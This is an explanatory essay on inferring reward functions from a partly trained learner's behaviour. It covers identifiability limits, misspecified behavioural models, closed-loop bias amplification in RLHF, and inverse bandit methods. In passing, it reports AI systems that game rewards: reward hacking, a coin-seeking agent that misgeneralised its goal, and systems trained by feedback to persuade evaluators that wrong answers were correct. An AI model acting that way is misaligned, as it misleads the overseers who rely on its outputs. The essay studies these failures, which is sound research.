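# Inferring an Objective from a Learner's Own Feedback-Trained Behaviour

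## What is inferred, from whose behaviour, and where the circle closes

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. A reward function gives each action or outcome a number for how good it is. Most methods assume that the agent is an expert. This assumption fails for a learner that is still in training and whose habits come partly from the feedback of a trainer, which may be a person, a model or a program. This matters most when developers use the inferred reward to train the same learner further, because errors in the inference can then affect how the learner behaves.

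### Rewards, policies and inference

Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, from reward to behaviour. An agent tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat whose reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the heater switches on and off at random, but after many trials it comes on when the room is cold. The rule that links situations to actions is called the policy, and it is usually a probability distribution over the possible actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes language models in the same terms. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the policy is the model's probabilities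 for that next piece. The reward is missing, however, because nobody can write one down for a helpful answer the way an engineer can for the thermostat, in one line.

In learning from human preferences, people compare two attempts and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip this way, from hundreds of judgements by people who watched two videos and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. For language models, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model to follow requests, then fit a reward model to human comparisons, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The last step normally penalises the language model for departing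 from a reference policy, a saved earlier version of the model.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Abbeel and Ng use driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one aim against another, but an algorithm can estimate the trade-off from an expert's driving. Plain imitation would copy the driver's actions, while a reward function can also guide behaviour on roads the driver never took.

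Every such inference needs a behavioural model, an assumption that links reward to behaviour. The model may assume that the agent is optimal, always taking the best action, or noisily optimal, taking better actions more often. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out under a stated behavioural model, though often it would not. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Later work often assumed noisily optimal behaviour instead, but still treated the agent's policy as fixed. Giles and Chan's *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) points out that standard techniques tend to assume an unchanging policy, whereas people facing something new change their behaviour as they learn.

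Russell had already asked in a 1998 paper whether one could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Guo, Agrawal and colleagues quote this question in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2022), and think a learner may even be a better subject than an expert. An expert shows only which option is best, but the moment at which a learner gives up on an inferior option can carry information about how inferior it is.

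### Three things a recovered reward might estimate

Suppose a company is halfway through training an assistant. The company's intended objective is for the assistant to give correct answers. The feedback signal is the preference that raters express, and these raters read quickly and like correct answers but also long ones. What the assistant has come to pursue under this training may match neither. An engineer who infers a reward from the assistant's outputs gets a single function, the recovered reward, and could take it for an estimate of any of these three.

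An invented example shows how much the intended objective, the raters' preferences and the inferred objective can differ. Suppose the intended objective gives 2 points for a correct answer and nothing for length, while the raters' preferences amount to 2 points for correctness and 1 for length. A noisily optimal agent is usually defined as one that picks each option with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. Fully trained on the raters' signal, such an agent would be right 88 per cent of the time and long-winded 73 per cent of the time. The half-trained assistant is already long-winded 73 per cent of the time, because length is easy to learn, but it is right only 60 per cent of the time. An engineer who assumes that the assistant is noisily optimal and works backwards from its behaviour recovers 1 point for length and 0.4 for correctness.

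This estimate is badly wrong about the intended objective, because it puts length, which the company does not value at all, above correctness. It matches the raters' signal on length but is too low on correctness by a factor of five. Whether it describes what the assistant pursues depends on why the assistant gets things wrong. If the assistant lacks the knowledge, its wrong answers are no evidence about its aims. If training has so far mainly taught it to look thorough, 0.4 may be about right. The outputs alone may not show which explanation is correct. A claim to have "recovered the reward" means little unless it specifies whether the target is the intended objective, the raters' signal or what the assistant pursues.

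The raters in the example are plausible, though they probably favour length more strongly than real raters do. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that the answers people choose are only slightly longer on average than the ones they reject. Lambert suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. Even a modest bias in the signal can account for much of what training does. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found in 2024 that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF appeared to bring to chat models.

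Rudner and Toner draw a similar three-way division for machine learning in general, between the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system is observed to do). But what a system does may not show which objective it is pursuing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had predicted the same behaviour, so an observer could not have determined from any amount of training data which one the agent had learned.

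Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names the two gaps. Specification gaming results from a flawed specification, where the feedback signal departs from the intended objective. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the learner acquires an unintended goal that still fits its training data. A recovered reward can reflect either problem. Specification gaming calls for better feedback, while goal misgeneralisation calls for more varied training situations.

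### Open and closed loops

An observer who infers a reward but does not act on the estimate is running an open loop. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. A predictor sees a learner's actions, but not the rewards the learner receives, and estimates the reward function while the learner is still improving. Their example is a film service whose user is still discovering their taste and tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. The early choices are poor data, from which the service may wrongly infer that the user loves musicals. If the service only records this estimate, the user's taste develops as it would have anyway, and later choices can correct the mistake. But once the service uses the estimate to decide which films to show, it influences the choices from which it infers.

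Much of the work on language models has kept the loop open, or mostly open, because its purpose is to audit models. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) recovers reward functions from RLHF-trained models as a diagnostic, treating the models' outputs as expert demonstrations. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the objective a model picked up in alignment training to find and repair reward hacking, which is scoring well by means the trainer did not intend. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) also uses its inferred reward in a new round of RLHF, which reduces toxic output about as much as the ground-truth alignment process does. A single pass like this can transmit an error once. The loop closes when a learner is trained on a reward inferred from its own behaviour, and its new behaviour is then used to infer the next reward.

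Step by step, the closed loop goes like this:

1. The learner responds to a batch of tasks with its current policy. Data from the current version of the learner is on-policy data.
2. The trainer scores or compares the responses, and training shifts the policy towards those that did well.
3. An inference procedure takes the learner's behaviour, applies a behavioural model and returns a recovered reward.
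4. Further training makes the responses that the recovered reward favours more likely, usually with a penalty for straying from the reference policy.
5. The changed learner produces a new batch. The process returns to step 3, or to step 2 if the trainer is still taking part.

The learner's early mistakes introduce error at step 1, and the trainer's blind spots introduce more at step 2. Both can then appear to be preferences at step 3, because an expert's repeated mistake looks just like a choice.

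More feedback helps with only one of the two sources of error. If the assistant gets a date wrong and the raters know the date, another round of rating tends to correct the mistake, but it does nothing about a flaw that the raters cannot see or that they like. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a student who gets marks by copying the homework answers instead of learning the material. Setting more homework and marking it the same way would not help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. A reward inferred perfectly from those systems would include a bonus for persuasion.

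Developers can complete this loop without writing down a reward at step 3. Self-distillation trains a model to match the outputs of a copy of itself, sometimes one given extra information. Expert iteration samples or searches for attempts, keeps the best, trains the learner to imitate them, and repeats. In self-rewarding, the learner scores its own outputs, and those scores serve as the reward for its next round of training.

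Each of these methods still uses a reward. In expert iteration, the reward is the filter that decides which attempts to keep. In self-distillation, identifying the reward takes some algebra. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) gives one copy of a model the problem and its solution, gives the other copy only the problem, and compares this to a student reviewing a worked answer. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show that a closely related method is equivalent to reinforcement learning on an inferred reward. That reward is high for outputs that become more probable when the model is shown an expert demonstration. It is closely related to the implicit reward in the literature, which is calculated by comparing a trained model's output probabilities with those of its reference policy.

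The methods differ a good deal in how much outside information they use. A program that checks arithmetic can reject an answer in which the learner had high confidence, and an expert's demonstration can contain information the learner lacked. A learner that grades its own work, with no other source of evidence, can use only its existing judgement.

### What can happen to an error

An error can fade, persist or grow over repeated rounds. If it persists because later rounds provide no evidence against it, this is called lock-in. Bias amplification means that a bias becomes stronger or more frequent from one round to the next.

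Any of these outcomes is possible for the assistant with the invented numbers, depending on how its developers use the recovered reward of 1 point for length and 0.4 for correctness. If they train it until it is noisily optimal for that reward alone, it will be long-winded 73 per cent of the time and right 60 per cent of the time, as before. The next inference will then recover the same reward, so the error is locked in.

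Suppose instead that training starts from the current policy and adds the recovered reward with equal weight. The same habits now count twice, once in the policy and once in the reward the engineer inferred from it. Over two rounds, the share of long-winded answers rises from 73 to 88 to 98 per cent. The share of correct answers also rises, from 60 to 69 to 84 per cent, because the assistant was already right more often than not. On a subject where it began with 40 per cent correct, the same two rounds would lower that share to 31 and then 16 per cent. The procedure strengthens whichever behaviour was in the majority, whether it is good or bad.

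Mistakes fade only with evidence from outside the learner. If the raters return in each round and training follows their signal, accuracy rises towards 88 per cent and the early mistake largely disappears. Length stays at 73 per cent because the raters favour it. Removing that error would take a trainer without that preference, or a check that ignores length.

Real training is more complicated than this arithmetic, and only evidence can settle which outcome is typical. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the preference data. This shows that the bias grows between the data and the model trained on it, but not that it would grow again if the model's own outputs became the data for another round.

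## Which rewards a learner's behaviour can and cannot reveal

Many reward functions are consistent with the behaviour of even a flawless expert, however long it is observed. A recovered reward can therefore be wrong even when neither the learner nor the trainer has made a mistake. The reward is harder to infer from a learner, because its choices depend on how far its training has progressed as well as on the reward used to train it.

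### Many rewards fit one policy

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* works out the full set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal, and the set is large. It always includes a reward of zero for everything because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal if nothing earns any reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb that nothing in the behaviour supports.

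Potential shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Give every situation *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adjust the reward for each move by the difference in potential:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here *a* is the action, *s′* is the situation it leads to, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting point, which the agent cannot change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping never alters which policy is optimal, and that the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

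Suppose an assistant can answer at once for 1 point, or check its draft for 0 points and then answer for 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, checking first is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is 0.8 more than answering at once. Now give the checked draft a potential of 5 and everything else a potential of 0. Checking earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and answering afterwards earns 2 − 5 = −3. Checking first is still worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.8, and answering at once is still worth 1. Both sets of rewards therefore predict the same choices, even though someone who read the second set as a description of motives would conclude that the assistant likes checking and dislikes answering.

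Watching the assistant learn would not necessarily reveal which rewards it received. Many learning algorithms keep Q-values, running estimates of how much total reward each action will bring. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Q-values based on the same potentials. The two make the same updates throughout training, so for a broad class of policies, an observer could not tell from their behaviour which learner received the shaping rewards and which started with different Q-values.

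How much ambiguity remains depends on the behavioural model. Researchers mostly use three: the optimal, the Boltzmann-rational and the maximum-entropy model. The Boltzmann-rational model, the usual version of noisy optimality, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the highest expected discounted reward the agent could get after taking action a in state s. The parameter β represents the agent's rationality, and a higher β makes bad choices rarer. The maximum-entropy model describes an agent that gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour random, so it tends to favour situations that leave many options open.

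*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same two kinds of change to a reward cannot be detected from either a Boltzmann-rational or a maximum-entropy policy, even with unlimited data. One is potential shaping. The other, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose an assistant runs a web search that succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for searching, whatever happens, produces the same behaviour as 2 for a success and 0 for a failure, or 0 for a success and 2 for a failure.

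This ambiguity is harmless if the behavioural model is right and the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that shaping, redistribution and positive scaling are exactly the changes that preserve the ranking of all policies. An optimal policy is less informative. It identifies the best policies, provided that it sometimes takes every action tied for best, but except in trivial cases it does not determine how the other policies rank. For example, an expert who always checks before answering does not reveal whether answering without checking is slightly worse or disastrous.

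RLHF learns from preference comparisons. Suppose people compare short stretches of behaviour and make Boltzmann-style errors, which are more frequent when the two stretches are close in value. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons then determine the reward exactly, apart from rewards for events that cannot happen. If people compare only complete attempts, the comparisons leave some potential shaping undetermined. Judges who never err reveal less, because the error rate shows how large the gap in value is. At rationality 1, an answer that wins 73 per cent of comparisons is ahead by 1 point and an answer that wins 88 per cent is ahead by 2, but a perfect judge would choose both every time. When outcomes involve chance, knowing only their order may not be enough to work out the best policy, since the agent has to weigh likely small gains against unlikely large ones. The advantage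 of noisy judges depends on their errors following the Boltzmann formula precisely, which real raters' errors are unlikely to do.

None of these guarantees holds once the environment changes. If the search tool improves and succeeds nine times in ten, the three rewards for searching are worth 1, 1.8 and 0.2 on average, although no earlier behaviour could have distinguished them. Even a tiny change can be enough, such as lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89. In the checking example, if the checked draft has a potential of −100 instead of 5, checking loses 90 points and the answer after it earns 102, which is still worth 1.8 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89, checking is worth only 0.78, less than the 1 point for answering at once. Under the original reward, it would be worth 1.78 and would remain the better choice.

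Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. After any change in the discount factor, however small, or any change in what actions lead to, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include some that differ about as much as two rewards can. These are worst cases. An inference method built to keep the numbers small would not produce −90 and 102, but that constraint would come from the engineer. Bayesian methods, which researchers have also applied to language models, return a spread of plausible rewards instead of a single one, though the spread still depends on the behavioural model.

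### Reading a learner as an expert

For a learner partway through training, the behavioural model itself is usually wrong. Take a learner that chooses option A 60 per cent of the time and option B 40 per cent. Under the Boltzmann model, the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the gap in reward, so an engineer can work backwards:

R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) × ln(0.6/0.4) = (1/β) × ln 1.5

At rationality 1 this is about 0.41. If the learner really is a finished, noisily optimal agent with that rationality, the estimate is correct.

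Suppose instead that the feedback signal favours A by 2 points but the learner has not finished training. It began by choosing A 50 per cent of the time, now does so 60 per cent of the time, and would eventually reach 88. The inferred gap then has the right sign but is only a fifth of the true size. Or suppose that the learner began with a strong habit of choosing B, and still chooses B 60 per cent of the time. The formula then gives ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, and the engineer wrongly concludes that B is better. More data only makes the engineer more confident in this conclusion, since the standard error falls to about 0.02 after 10,000 independent choices.

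Lowering the rationality parameter β can correct the estimate for the unfinished learner. At β = 0.2, a 60 to 40 split implies a gap of about 2. No positive β can correct the estimate for the mistaken learner, because dividing −0.41 by a positive number leaves it negative. A single β also has to fit everything the learner does, even though the learner picks up some things faster than others. The half-trained assistant in the earlier example had fully learned its raters' preference for length but not their preference for correctness. Setting β to 0.2 would raise the inferred reward for correctness to the correct value of 2, but it would also raise the reward for length from 1 to 5.

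The effect of this uneven progress is easiest to see from the four kinds of answer the assistant can give:

| Kind of answer | Raters' signal | Recovered reward (β = 1) | Share of the assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| Correct and short | 2 | 0.4 | 16% |
| Wrong and long | 1 | 1.0 | 29% |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 0 | 11% |

The recovered reward matches the raters' judgements about the best and worst kinds of answer, but it ranks a long wrong answer above a short correct one.

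A learner can also look mistaken when it is choosing well for its own level of skill. In the Boltzmann model, each action's value assumes that the agent will act optimally from then on. Suppose the assistant checks its drafts but uses the check properly only 40 per cent of the time, so that the later answer brings 0.8 points on average instead of 2. Checking is then worth 0.72 to this assistant and answering at once is worth 1, so it is right to skip the check. But an observer who assumes that the assistant would always use the check properly will infer that the raters place little value on a checked answer.

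### When a wrong behavioural model does no harm

Skalse and Abate work out when an engineer can infer the right reward from an agent's behaviour despite using a wrong behavioural model. The engineer assumes one relationship between reward and behaviour, but the agent follows another. The engineer's algorithm returns a reward that would explain the behaviour if the assumption were true. The assumption is robust to the error if this reward is always equivalent to the true one. Equivalence can mean that both rewards have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter definition, that they rank all policies in the same order.

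If only the optimal policies matter, inference based on the Boltzmann model can work even when the agent doesn't follow the formula, provided that the agent gives every action some probability and makes the best actions the most probable in each situation. Skalse and Abate prove that no weaker condition is enough. An unfinished learner that chooses the better of two options 60 per cent of the time meets the condition, but a mistaken one that chooses it only 40 per cent of the time does not. The assistant in the table also meets it if the target is the raters' signal, because it gives correct, long answers more often than any other kind. But the condition has to hold in every situation, and an assistant that is right 60 per cent of the time overall may still be wrong most of the time on some subjects.

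If the whole ranking must be right, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only in its value of β, and the maximum-entropy model only in the weight on its bonus for randomness. The middle rows of the table come out in the wrong order because uneven progress is not equivalent to a wrong value of β. The optimal model cannot be wrong at all by either standard. The ranking matters because, as Skalse and colleagues note, practical training algorithms may never reach an optimal policy. For example, when the assistant cannot yet answer a question both correctly and at length, a reward like the one in the table would favour a long wrong answer.

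A nearly correct model of behaviour can still give a badly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for exact opposites. They prove that if behaviour varies continuously with reward, as it does in the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, an arbitrarily small disturbance to the policy can produce an error of any size up to the maximum. For example, at rationality 1 an agent that values A 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time, and an agent with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time. The policies differ by half a percentage point, so anyone estimating them from a few thousand choices could easily confuse them.

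Skalse and Abate point out that the problem their proof identifies arises only for rewards very close to zero, which they expect to be unusual. Early in training, however, a learner may choose almost evenly between its options whatever the trainer wants. The recovered reward will then be close to zero, and a small disturbance can reverse its sign.

Errors about the setting can do similar damage. Skalse and Abate prove that if the engineer assumes a slightly wrong discount factor, or slightly wrong probabilities for an action's outcomes, none of the three standard models can guarantee an error in the inferred reward below 0.5, roughly the distance between two unrelated rewards. Their theorems show that large errors are possible, not that they are typical. They cite a 2021 empirical study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors, but that the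 errors can shrink as the model becomes more accurate. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, even if no realistic improvement guarantees a small error.

### Inferring the reward and the irrationality together

An engineer who does not know how irrational a learner is might try to infer both its irrationality and its reward from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They had humans in mind, but their formal set-up applies to any agent. They divide the agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and gaps in skill. The observer knows the policy perfectly and tries to infer the planner and the reward from it.

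Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward, and the proof is nearly trivial. For any policy and any reward, a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy connects the two. This is a problem for an AI system that has to act for the agent's benefit. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the system adopts, its regret could be at least half the worst possible. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result, measured by the agent's true reward.

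Scientists often face several explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. They find three absurd explanations that are almost as short as any explanation can be:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner just outputs the observed behaviour.
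- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and its planner takes the most rewarding action at each step.
- The agent wants to avoid doing what it does, and its planner takes the least rewarding action at each step.

Any explanation of the learner's behaviour must contain enough information to produce the policy, and once a program has the policy, each of these explanations takes only a little more code.

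Simplicity also gives almost no reason to choose between a sensible explanation and its reverse. A planner that pursues a reward imperfectly behaves identically to one that works against the reversed reward, and the program for the second is barely longer. For example, a learner that chooses B 60 per cent of the time might prefer B and be fairly good at getting what it prefers, or prefer A and be fairly bad at it.

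To show that a preference for simplicity would lead to an absurd explanation, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible explanation to be considerably more complex than the absurd one. They call this claim a conjecture and offer arguments for it, but no proof. A sensible explanation would have to specify how strong each human bias is in each situation. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and people even disagree with their own earlier judgements. Nobody has found a simple method, despite a very long search.

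The conjecture is the weakest part of the case. If the behaviour really did come from something like a planner pursuing a reward, a sensible explanation could be extremely complex and still be the shortest way to produce that behaviour. The absurd explanations would then have to include the sensible one to generate the policy, which would make them longer. But the difference would be small and would depend on the programming language, so an observer could not rely on it much. The problem of the reversed reward remains even if the conjecture is false.

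Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People infer one another's wishes fairly well, so they must share some assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. One option is to start from noisy rationality and adjust the planner to fit the data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried to learn a behavioural model from data in 2019 and concluded that this has significant practical difficulties. An engineer could instead assume that a learner does better than chance, which would rule out the reversed reward, but this assumption is false on exactly those subjects where the learner is still mistaken.

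Another reply is to observe the agent in several environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for a maximum-entropy agent, two different discount factors or sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity that shaping leaves. In the checking example, at a discount factor of 0.9 and rationality 1, a noisily optimal assistant checks its draft 69 per cent of the time under both the original reward and the version with −90 and 102. At 0.89 it still checks 69 per cent of the time under the original reward, but only 45 per cent under the other, so observing it at both discount factors distinguishes the two rewards.

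Observing a learner in several environments can narrow down its reward only if the same behavioural model holds in all of them. An unknown planner may err differently in each one, so Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity can remain however many are observed. A learner's skill does vary between environments, because it has practised some tasks more than others. Developers can still learn something by changing only the information available to the learner. If an assistant's wrong answers disappear when it is given the relevant facts, ignorance probably caused them. Even this test needs the normative assumption that the facts change what the assistant knows but not its aims.

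Developers also know far more about a learner than a psychologist knows about a person. They have its starting policy, its update rule and often every score the trainer gave, which narrow the range of possible planners. If a learner now chooses A 40 per cent of the time, training has made A more likely if the learner started at 20 per cent, but less likely if it started at 50. A sequence of policies can therefore contain information that no single policy does.

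Such knowledge helps more with recovering the feedback signal than with identifying what the learner has come to pursue. The coin-collecting agent's developers knew exactly how they had rewarded it, but this did not show which goal it had learned. Steven Byrnes raised a similar problem about people in a comment to Armstrong on the AI Alignment Forum, asking whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a function that converts it into beliefs, preferences and biases. Developers have a complete description of a neural network in its weights, but no reliable function of this kind.

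## What can be learned by watching the learner improve

A record of how an expert learned might show how far behind the rejected options were, which the expert's final choices do not. Suppose an assistant has three search tools and ends up always using the best one. If it dropped one of the weaker tools after thirty searches but kept trying the other for several hundred, the one it kept trying was probably closer in quality to the best.

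### Reading rewards from abandoned options

Researchers usually study this kind of choice as a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. The learner chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward whose average is fixed but unknown to the learner, and a choice affects later rounds only through what the learner finds out. Regret is the total reward the learner loses compared with choosing the best arm every time. If one search tool succeeds 70 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, an assistant that uses the worse one for 100 of its searches has an expected regret of 100 × 0.2 = 20. A learner has low regret if its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

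Guo and colleagues introduced the "inverse bandit" problem, in which an observer sees which arm a learner chooses in each round, but not the rewards, and has to estimate every arm's average reward. The observer is also told the best arm's average reward, but not which arm it is. Without that number, the observer could infer at most the gaps between arms, because adding the same amount to every arm's rewards would not change the learner's behaviour.

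How accurate the observer can be depends on how often the learner tried the arm in question. If the learner is expected to choose an inferior arm *n* times, the average error in the estimate of its reward has a lower bound:

error ≥ (1/16) × min(1/√n, 1)

For an arm tried 25 times the bound is 0.0125, and for one tried 400 times it is about 0.003. More exactly, for any bandit whose arms pay off between a quarter and three quarters of the time, there is a second bandit such that no estimation method can have an error below the bound on both. This is because even an observer who saw every reward would have only *n* noisy samples of an arm tried *n* times, and the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Real errors will be larger than the bound. For example, the average of 25 payoffs from a tool that works half the time has a standard error of 0.1, eight times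 the bound.

Whenever the learner tries an inferior arm, it gives up some expected reward and the observer gains information, so their interests are opposed. The worst arms are the hardest to measure because a good learner drops them soonest.

Guo and colleagues show that an observer who knows the learner's algorithm can get close to this limit. In successive elimination, for example, the learner tries all the remaining arms in turn and keeps an average for each, with a margin of error that narrows with more tries. It drops an arm for good once that arm's average trails the leader's by more than two margins. Since the arm trails by about two margins when it is dropped, the observer can use two margins as an estimate of the gap. A standard margin is √(2 ln T / n), where *T* is the total number of rounds and *n* is the number of times the arm has been tried. Over 10,000 rounds, the estimated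 gap is 0.86 for an arm dropped after 100 tries and 0.43 for one dropped after 400.

Another common algorithm, upper confidence bound, adds the margin to each arm's average and chooses the arm with the highest total. A rarely chosen arm keeps a wide margin, so the learner tries it again now and then and never eliminates it. The observer looks instead for the last time the learner tried the arm before going back to its favourite. The two totals must have been almost equal then, so the difference between the averages was about the same as the difference between the margins, which the observer can calculate.

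For both algorithms, the error shrinks almost as fast as it would if the observer could see the rewards. An observer who knows the algorithm but not the exact width of its margins can estimate the gaps up to a common factor, which is enough to tell, for example, that one arm is twice as far behind as another. An estimate based only on how often the learner chose each arm can stay wrong by a fixed proportion, however long the record is, because it ignores when the learner made each choice.

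In simulations with two arms, the squared error was roughly inversely proportional to the learner's regret. Guo and colleagues also tried the method on battery charging, where each arm was a charging protocol and the reward was the battery's lifetime, taken from both real measurements and physical simulation. The observer could estimate battery lifetime under each of 20 protocols using only the order of the experiments, and longer records gave better estimates.

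Some low-regret learners reveal almost nothing about the size of rewards. An explore-then-commit learner chooses at random for a set period, on the order of T^(2/3) of its T rounds, and then uses only the arm with the best average reward. Over a million rounds, it might choose at random for 10,000 and then use one arm for the other 990,000. Although it explores a great deal, its random choices do not depend on the rewards, and its final choice shows only which arm had the best average. An observer would therefore see much the same record whether the gap between the arms' average rewards was 0.1 or 0.4.

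### What low regret does and does not reveal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove results for two broad classes of learner when the observer does not know the algorithm. One class is no-regret learners, which can use any method as long as their average regret per round goes to zero. The observer can identify the best action from watching such a learner, but not how much better it is than the others.

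The observer can find a good action just by copying the learner. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the observer predicts in every round that the learner's previous action is the best one, its total loss exceeds the learner's by at most 1. The predictions improve as the learner's choices improve.

The proof that reward sizes cannot be inferred uses a learner that chooses the same action in every round. This learner has zero regret if that action gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0, but also if all the actions give the same reward. Its behaviour is identical in both cases, so any estimate of the rewards must be badly wrong in at least one of them, and further observation does not help. Such a learner is atypical, but it meets the definition of no regret, so no guarantee of recovering reward sizes can cover all no-regret learners.

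The other class consists of learners that become Boltzmann-rational. At each step the learner applies the Boltzmann formula to its current estimate of the rewards, and that estimate converges on the true rewards. The observer can also recover how much the rewards differ, by treating the share of times the learner has chosen each action as its policy and working backwards through the formula. Suppose A is worth 1 point more than B, and a learner with a rationality of 1 chooses evenly for its first 100 rounds and then chooses A 73 per cent of the time. The estimated gap is 0.89 after 1,000 rounds and 0.99 after 10,000, because the early choices make up a smaller and smaller share of the record.

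This guarantee depends on the observer knowing the rationality parameter and the sum of all the rewards, which fixes the zero point. It weakens when the learner rarely chooses some actions. It also applies only to a learner that never becomes an expert. The learner in the example eventually knows that A is better, yet it still chooses B 27 per cent of the time and loses 0.27 points per round. The observer can infer the size of the gap from these permanent mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality is not a model of learning or exploration, so they must also assume that the learner's estimates converge.

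The impossibility result is compatible with the work on inverse bandits because the observer in that work knows which algorithm the learner uses. Guo and colleagues recover reward sizes from successive elimination and upper confidence bound, both of which are no-regret algorithms. Knowing only that a learner has low regret tells the observer less, since many different procedures can achieve it. An observer who knows that the learner uses successive elimination can rule out the problematic case in the proof, where the learner chooses one action from the start. If all the arms were equal, successive elimination would usually go on alternating between them, and if one were far better, it would soon drop the rest. Knowing the algorithm therefore lets the observer infer the size of the rewards, provided that the algorithm responds to it, which explore-then-commit does not.

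A company that trains its own assistant knows the algorithm, so it is closer to the observer in the inverse bandit problem than to an observer who knows only that regret is low. But a neural network does not store a list of arms with a margin for each, so the company has to look for the same information in how the policy changes.

### Comparing successive policies

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) infers the reward from two consecutive policies. Its example is a man who watches a friend learn a board game from her grandfather. He does not speak their language, so he has to work out the aim of the game from how her play improves, and he hopes to play better than either of them.

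The method relies on an assumption about each update, called soft policy improvement. The learner works out the value of every action on the basis that it will carry on with its old policy afterwards, and then adopts a new policy that makes better actions exponentially more likely:

π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(Q₁(s, a)/α)

Here π₂ is the new policy, Q₁ is the value of an action under the old policy π₁, including a bonus for keeping behaviour random, and α is the weight on that bonus. If this is exactly how the learner updates, the observer can reverse the calculation:

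r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ E[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂)]

The first term gives the value of the action. The second corrects for what happens after the action, using a standard measure of how much the two policies differ in the situation that follows. The result equals the true reward apart from potential shaping, the same ambiguity that remains when the observer sees a single policy.

In a small grid world where the observer knew both policies exactly, Jacq and colleagues recovered a reward that trained a new agent to the best possible score, 5.68. The two observed policies had scored −19.7 and 0.72. When the observer had only samples of behaviour and a wrong value of α, the agent trained on the recovered reward outscored learners that used soft policy iteration and soft value iteration. It scored slightly below a learner that used Q-learning (3.65 against 3.99), but the difference was within the spread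 of the results.

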